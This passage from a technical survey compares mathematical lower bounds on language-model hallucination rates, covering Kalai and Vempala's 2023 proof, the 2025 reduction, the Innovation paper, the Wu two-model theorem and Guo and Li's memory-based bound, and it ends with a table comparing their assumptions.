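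Such a measurement could show how much of a model's error rate the inequality explains, though it could not refute the inequality, which holds for any set of probabilities. By the exact equation behind the proof, errors come partly from misclassification and partly from the surplus, the probability that accepted errors have beyond the threshold. Misclassification would account for nearly all of a base model's wrong dates if the model spread its guesses about strangers' birthdays thinly across the year. But if it favoured a few dates for each person, as DeepSeek-V3's answer of 1 January for Adam Kalai suggests it might, most of the errors would be in the surplus, and the bound would capture little of them.

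## Other derivations of a minimum error rate

The 2025 inequality gives no useful minimum error rate for a model with a large calibration gap, or for questions where true answers are about as common as false ones. It also doesn't account for most errors that a model concentrates on a few wrong answers. Other proofs cover some of these cases by making different assumptions about the facts, the choice of model or the model's memory.

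### The 2023 proof

The theorem that Kalai and Vempala first circulated in 2023 has no prompts and no classifier. It begins with a random choice of world, which settles which statements are true and how often people write each one. The training data are n independent samples of that world's text, all of it true. Two assumptions make the facts arbitrary. Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and every unseen statement has the same average probability in the training distribution. For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 1 − η,

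err ≥ sr − Mis − (3/η) × |V|/|E| − √(6 ln(6/η)/n),

where sr is the singleton rate, here the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, and Mis measures miscalibration.

To calculate Mis, put all statements to which the model gives the same probability into one group, and replace the training distribution p by its average within each group. Call the result q. Mis is the total variation distance between p̂ and q, so a calibrated model has p̂ = q. (The theorem also allows wider groups that cover a range of probabilities.)

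The proof uses Good–Turing estimation to show that the total probability of the unseen statements under p is close to the singleton rate. Averaging within groups moves little of this probability to statements in the training data, because there are far fewer of those than unseen statements. A calibrated model therefore gives the unseen statements nearly as much total probability as p does, and nearly all of them are false.

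The calibration gap δ in the 2025 inequality is at most Mis when each group contains only statements of equal probability. Averaging p within each group to get q leaves the group's total probability unchanged, and the set A of accepted texts consists of whole groups, so q(A) = p(A). Therefore δ = |p̂(A) − q(A)|, which cannot exceed Mis, the largest difference between p̂ and q on any set.

Kalai and colleagues call the earlier result a special case of their reduction, and we can check this without prompts. Suppose that the number of true statements is fixed, that unseen statements make up a share P of the training distribution on average, and that the classifier accepts a fraction a of them. It then misses at least (1 − a)P of the training text on average, and it accepts at least a − |V|/|E| of the errors. Since P is at most one, these rates add up to at least P − |V|/|E|. The 2025 inequality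 subtracts the size ratio once more, which gives

err ≥ P − 2|V|/|E| − δ on average.

The 2023 proof gives the same average bound with Mis in place of δ. Deriving the bound through a classifier therefore requires less calibration without weakening the result in this case. This approach also covers errors unrelated to unseen facts, such as those of the trigram model.

The two papers turn averages into high-probability statements differently. Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. This approach doesn't require the facts to be independent, but it divides the correction by η. At 99% confidence, the correction is 300 times |V|/|E|. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which exceeds a singleton rate of 0.20, so the bound gives no minimum error rate however much data there is. The 2025 theorem on arbitrary facts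 assumes that the correct answers are independent and uniformly random, and its size correction for birthdays is only 0.0055.

For facts such as what someone had for lunch, false statements outnumber true ones so heavily that the 2023 correction is close to zero. This makes the 2023 theorem the stronger one for small data sets. With 10,000 examples, it subtracts 0.06 to allow for unlucky samples, whereas the 2025 theorem subtracts 0.90. The 2023 theorem also holds when there is some dependence between facts. If no unseen statement is more than r times as likely to be true as the average one, and none has an expected probability more than r times the average, the 2023 correction is r times as large.

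The 2023 proof handles paraphrases more conveniently than the 2025 reduction. It first maps each document to the fact it states, so two wordings of one fact count as one. The 2025 reduction treats each response separately, so extra wordings can inflate its size ratio. For texts without prompts, we can avoid this by applying Corollary 1 to the facts a model states instead of its exact words.

The 2023 theorem allows something like abstention, because a document that states no fact counts as true. A model can therefore avoid errors by generating text without claims. But the theorem doesn't include prompts, so it can't describe a model that declines questions about some people and answers questions about others.

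### Counting what is new

Kalai and Vempala considered replacing calibration with a more familiar requirement, such as low cross-entropy, but gave a counterexample showing that low cross-entropy on long texts does not by itself force a model to err often. Any model can be changed to output only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its error rate is then below 1%, but its cross-entropy rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats per document. This increase is small for a long document, whose cross-entropy might be hundreds of nats.

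In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava instead study how much of a model's output is new. They keep the random world and the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and they also assume that at most K statements are true in total. Let U be the set of statements absent from the training data. A model's innovation rate is p̂(U), and the model innovates if this rate is above zero.

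Every error is an innovation, because the training data contain no errors. The converse holds with high probability:

if p̂(U) > 0, then err > 0 with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

The proof starts with any unseen statement that the model can generate. At most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, and each is equally likely to be true, so this one is true with probability at most K/|U|. The word "almost" in the paper's subtitle, *An Almost Characterization of Hallucination*, refers to the chance that everything the model invents happens to be true. The probability is over the worlds that could have produced the same training data, so it doesn't measure how often one particular model errs.

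For that, the paper has a bound on the rate. With probability at least 1 − η, for any η between K/|U| and 1,

err ≥ p̂(U) × (1 − K/(η|U|)).

Suppose the training data include the birthdays of 800 out of 1,000 people. A model devotes 20% of its output to the other 200 and has to guess their dates, so its innovation rate is 0.20. The 364,200 unseen statements are not all equally likely to be true, because a known birthday rules out the other 364 dates for that person. An appendix relaxes the assumption of equal likelihood by a factor r, which is about 5 here. We can then be at least 98.6% sure that the model makes some errors, and at least 90% sure that its error rate is 0.173 or more.

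These figures don't depend on how the model distributes its guesses. They hold even for the guesser, which sticks to one random date for each unknown person and whose calibration gap cancelled the 2025 minimum error rate.

Another theorem gives a weaker minimum error rate with higher confidence: err ≥ p̂(U)/(K + 1) with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. If a model spreads its output over many new statements, the K true ones can't make up much of the total. If it concentrates on one new statement, that statement is probably false. The guaranteed rate is tiny when there are many facts, such as 0.0002 for the 1,000 birthdays.

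Calibration implies innovation whenever some true statement is missing from the training data. A calibrated model gives every true statement some probability, because averaging within a group never reduces a positive probability to zero. The guesser shows that the converse fails. In numbers, the link is

p̂(U) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1) − Mis.

This guarantee is very weak. If unseen facts make up 20% of the training distribution and K is 1,000, a calibrated model need only have an innovation rate of 0.0002. The 2023 bound is far stronger for calibrated models when both of its assumptions hold. If only the assumption about truth holds, the 2023 correction grows in proportion to n and can make the bound useless on a large data set. The corrections in *Innovation* don't grow with n, so more training data can't remove errors unless it makes the model innovate less.

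The framework's simplicity limits what the theorem can show. The framework counts any statement that the training distribution can produce as a fact, and everything else as a hallucination. If nobody in the training text writes "I don't know", a model that abstains is both innovating and hallucinating by definition, so the theorem can't distinguish abstaining from guessing. The theorem also excludes facts that a model can work out. It assumes that new statements are equally likely to be true, but someone can easily write a correct sum that nobody has written before.

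Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. They trained models on 2,350 short customer reviews, generated new texts, and had a person and four language models judge whether each text was a review. The innovation rate closely followed the share of rejected texts for every judge. But the judges assessed whether a text made sense as a review, not whether it was true, and large language models generate sensible new sentences far more often than n-gram models do. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern models.

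### A restricted choice of models

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) shows, without assuming calibration, that hallucination is inevitable for learners that must choose from a fixed set of models. Some such restriction is needed because, as the paper points out, a learner free to output any distribution can recite its training data and never err. *Innovation* leaves out the restriction when it credits the paper with showing that hallucination is inevitable.

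In their main impossibility theorem the set contains just two models, p₁ and p₂. For every learner that must choose one of them, and every number of training examples, there is an error-free training distribution such that

one of the models has err = 0, but the learner picks the one with err = 1 with probability above 1/3.

Statements can be represented as points on a line from 0 to 1. Model p₁ generates points uniformly from the left half, and model p₂ does the same from the right half. In one world, every point in the left half is true, as are a large but finite number of points scattered at random over the right half. Half of the training examples come from the left half of the line and the rest from the scattered points. In the other world, the two halves are swapped. If the number of scattered points is much larger than the square of the number of training examples, the training data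 will probably contain no repeats, and data without repeats look the same in both worlds. The learner must still choose between p₁ and p₂, and in one of the worlds it will often choose the model whose statements are almost all false.

If we replace the line with a finite set of statements, about half of them are true, so the size ratio is about 1 and the 2025 inequality gives no useful minimum error rate, even for the model that nearly always errs. The learner fails because it can't abstain, recite or mix the two models. The theorem relies on this restriction instead of calibration, so it implies little about a large neural network, which can represent far more than two distributions. The theorem also concerns a worst case, in which the facts are chosen after we fix the learner and the amount of data.

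The same paper also proves that a learner can get its error rate below ε if it may output any distribution and knows a collection of candidate fact sets, one of which is correct, with finite VC dimension d. A number of examples of order (d/ε) × log(1/ε), plus a term for confidence, is enough. The learner keeps every candidate that contains all the training text, then looks for the most informative distribution that puts at most ε of its probability outside each remaining candidate. "Informative" can mean having high entropy, or generating plenty of text that was not in the training data. The method would be far too slow to run on real text. For birthdays, d is the number of people, so the theorem guarantees a low error rate only once the data contain several examples per person.

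A matching lower bound covers the case of less data. Suppose that one text is certainly valid and that a random half of 2d others are valid too. Wu and colleagues require the model to generate unseen texts at least as often as the training distribution does. On average, at least half of the new text it generates is then invalid. (The paper gives three quarters, which seems to be a mistake, but the conclusion that the learner needs at least on the order of d/ε examples still holds.) The probability that a model gives to unseen text is exactly the innovation rate. The lower bound therefore does not assume calibration, but it directly requires a certain amount of new text, which calibration would also have required.

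Impossibility proofs of this type derive from the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, by which every learning algorithm has some target that it fails to learn. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) also relies on such a proof.

### Limited memory

Most of the errors so far concern facts absent from the training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, rule out that cause. They count every claim outside the known facts as false, so a model with enough memory could avoid all errors by accepting the facts it has seen and rejecting everything else. A model with too little memory still makes errors, even when every fact occurs many times and the 2025 theorem on arbitrary facts gives no positive minimum error rate because the singleton rate is zero.

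Computer scientists call this task membership testing. A program stores a set of items and must later decide whether a given item belongs to it. In Guo and Li's version, as in the work of Xu and colleagues on rules and facts, the items are n random facts among far more false claims, and the model scores each claim from 0 to 1. Its memory is the number of bits of information that its parameters hold about which claims are facts. As facts become a vanishing share of all claims,

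bits per fact ≥ KL(scores on facts ‖ scores on non-facts),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. Some program achieves this limit. If the model only accepts or rejects, with a missed-valid rate m and an accepted-error rate a, the bound becomes

bits per fact ≥ (1 − m) log₂((1 − m)/a) + m log₂(m/(1 − a)).

With two bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact must also accept at least a quarter of all false claims. This minimum falls to 9.7% if the model rejects a fifth of the facts, and to 1.6% if it rejects half. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but it cannot bring the share of false claims accepted below the minimum for a given share of facts rejected.

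A thought experiment with an endless numbered list of random rules explains the figure of a quarter. Each rule accepts any given claim with probability 1/4, so the chance that it accepts all n facts is 1 in 4ⁿ, and we expect to find one that does among roughly the first 4ⁿ rules. Writing down its number takes about 2n bits, or two per fact. This rule accepts every fact, but it also accepts a quarter of everything else.

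In the limit where false claims outnumber facts without bound, the formula implies that a model that accepts any facts needs unlimited memory to reject every false claim. This holds only in that limit, and a finite list of birthdays can be free of errors.

Two bits per fact could also go towards remembering some facts perfectly and forgetting the rest. Guo and Li prove that this is not the best use of memory when the score is a probability and cross-entropy measures the errors. The unique optimum gives every fact the same high score. A share q of the false claims gets exactly that score too, the rest get zero, and

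bits per fact = log₂(1/q).

When some false claims share the facts' high score, no threshold can remove them without also rejecting every fact. Under cross-entropy, giving a fact a score of zero incurs an infinite loss, so the model accepts some false claims rather than score any fact as low as the claims it firmly rejects. This result depends on the choice of loss. If we only count wrong verdicts, models that forget some facts also lie on the optimal curve.

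The half of the 2025 proof about accepted errors extends these limits from judging to generation, without requiring calibration. If a model with two bits per fact gives every true statement a probability above the threshold 1/|E|, it must generate errors at least about 25% of the time, on average over random sets of facts, whatever its δ. It can avoid this minimum only by giving some true statements a probability no higher than the threshold, as the abstainer does.

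Guo and Li trained small transformers to tell 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all other such strings. Some of the other strings scored as high as the real ones, and more did when training gave the real strings more weight. In the model with one parameter per string, the scores implied about 12% more stored information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs), and those runs came within 14–22% of the minimum. Both experiments used labelled non-facts, which pretraining doesn't provide, and had the models score claims instead of generating text. They are good evidence for the memory trade-off in judging claims, but they don't measure how many of a chatbot's errors come from a shortage of memory.

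The theories lead to different expectations about models that look up documents before answering. Guo and Li expect this to help because the model relies less on its own memory. In *Innovation*, the documents only enlarge the set of seen statements, and a model that generates statements outside that set will still err. Both can be right, because a model with access to a fact can still generate something else.

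### The assumptions compared

In the table, "error-free" refers to the training text.

| Result | Data assumption | Calibration needed? | Role of a classifier | What the bound depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala, 2023 proof | Error-free; unseen statements equally likely to be true | Yes, across all levels of probability | None | Singleton rate, miscalibration, ratio of true to false statements |
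| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 reduction | Error-free | Only at one threshold; a large δ cancels the floor | The model's own probabilities with a threshold | IIV misclassification rate, size ratio, δ |
| *Innovation* | Error-free; few true statements; unseen ones equally likely to be true | No | None | Share of output absent from the training data |
| Wu and colleagues, two-model theorem | Error-free; worst-case facts | No; the learner must choose from a fixed set of models | None | Which models the learner may choose |
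| Guo and Li | Random facts, all known, among far more false claims | No | The theorem bounds the classifier's own errors | Bits of memory per fact |
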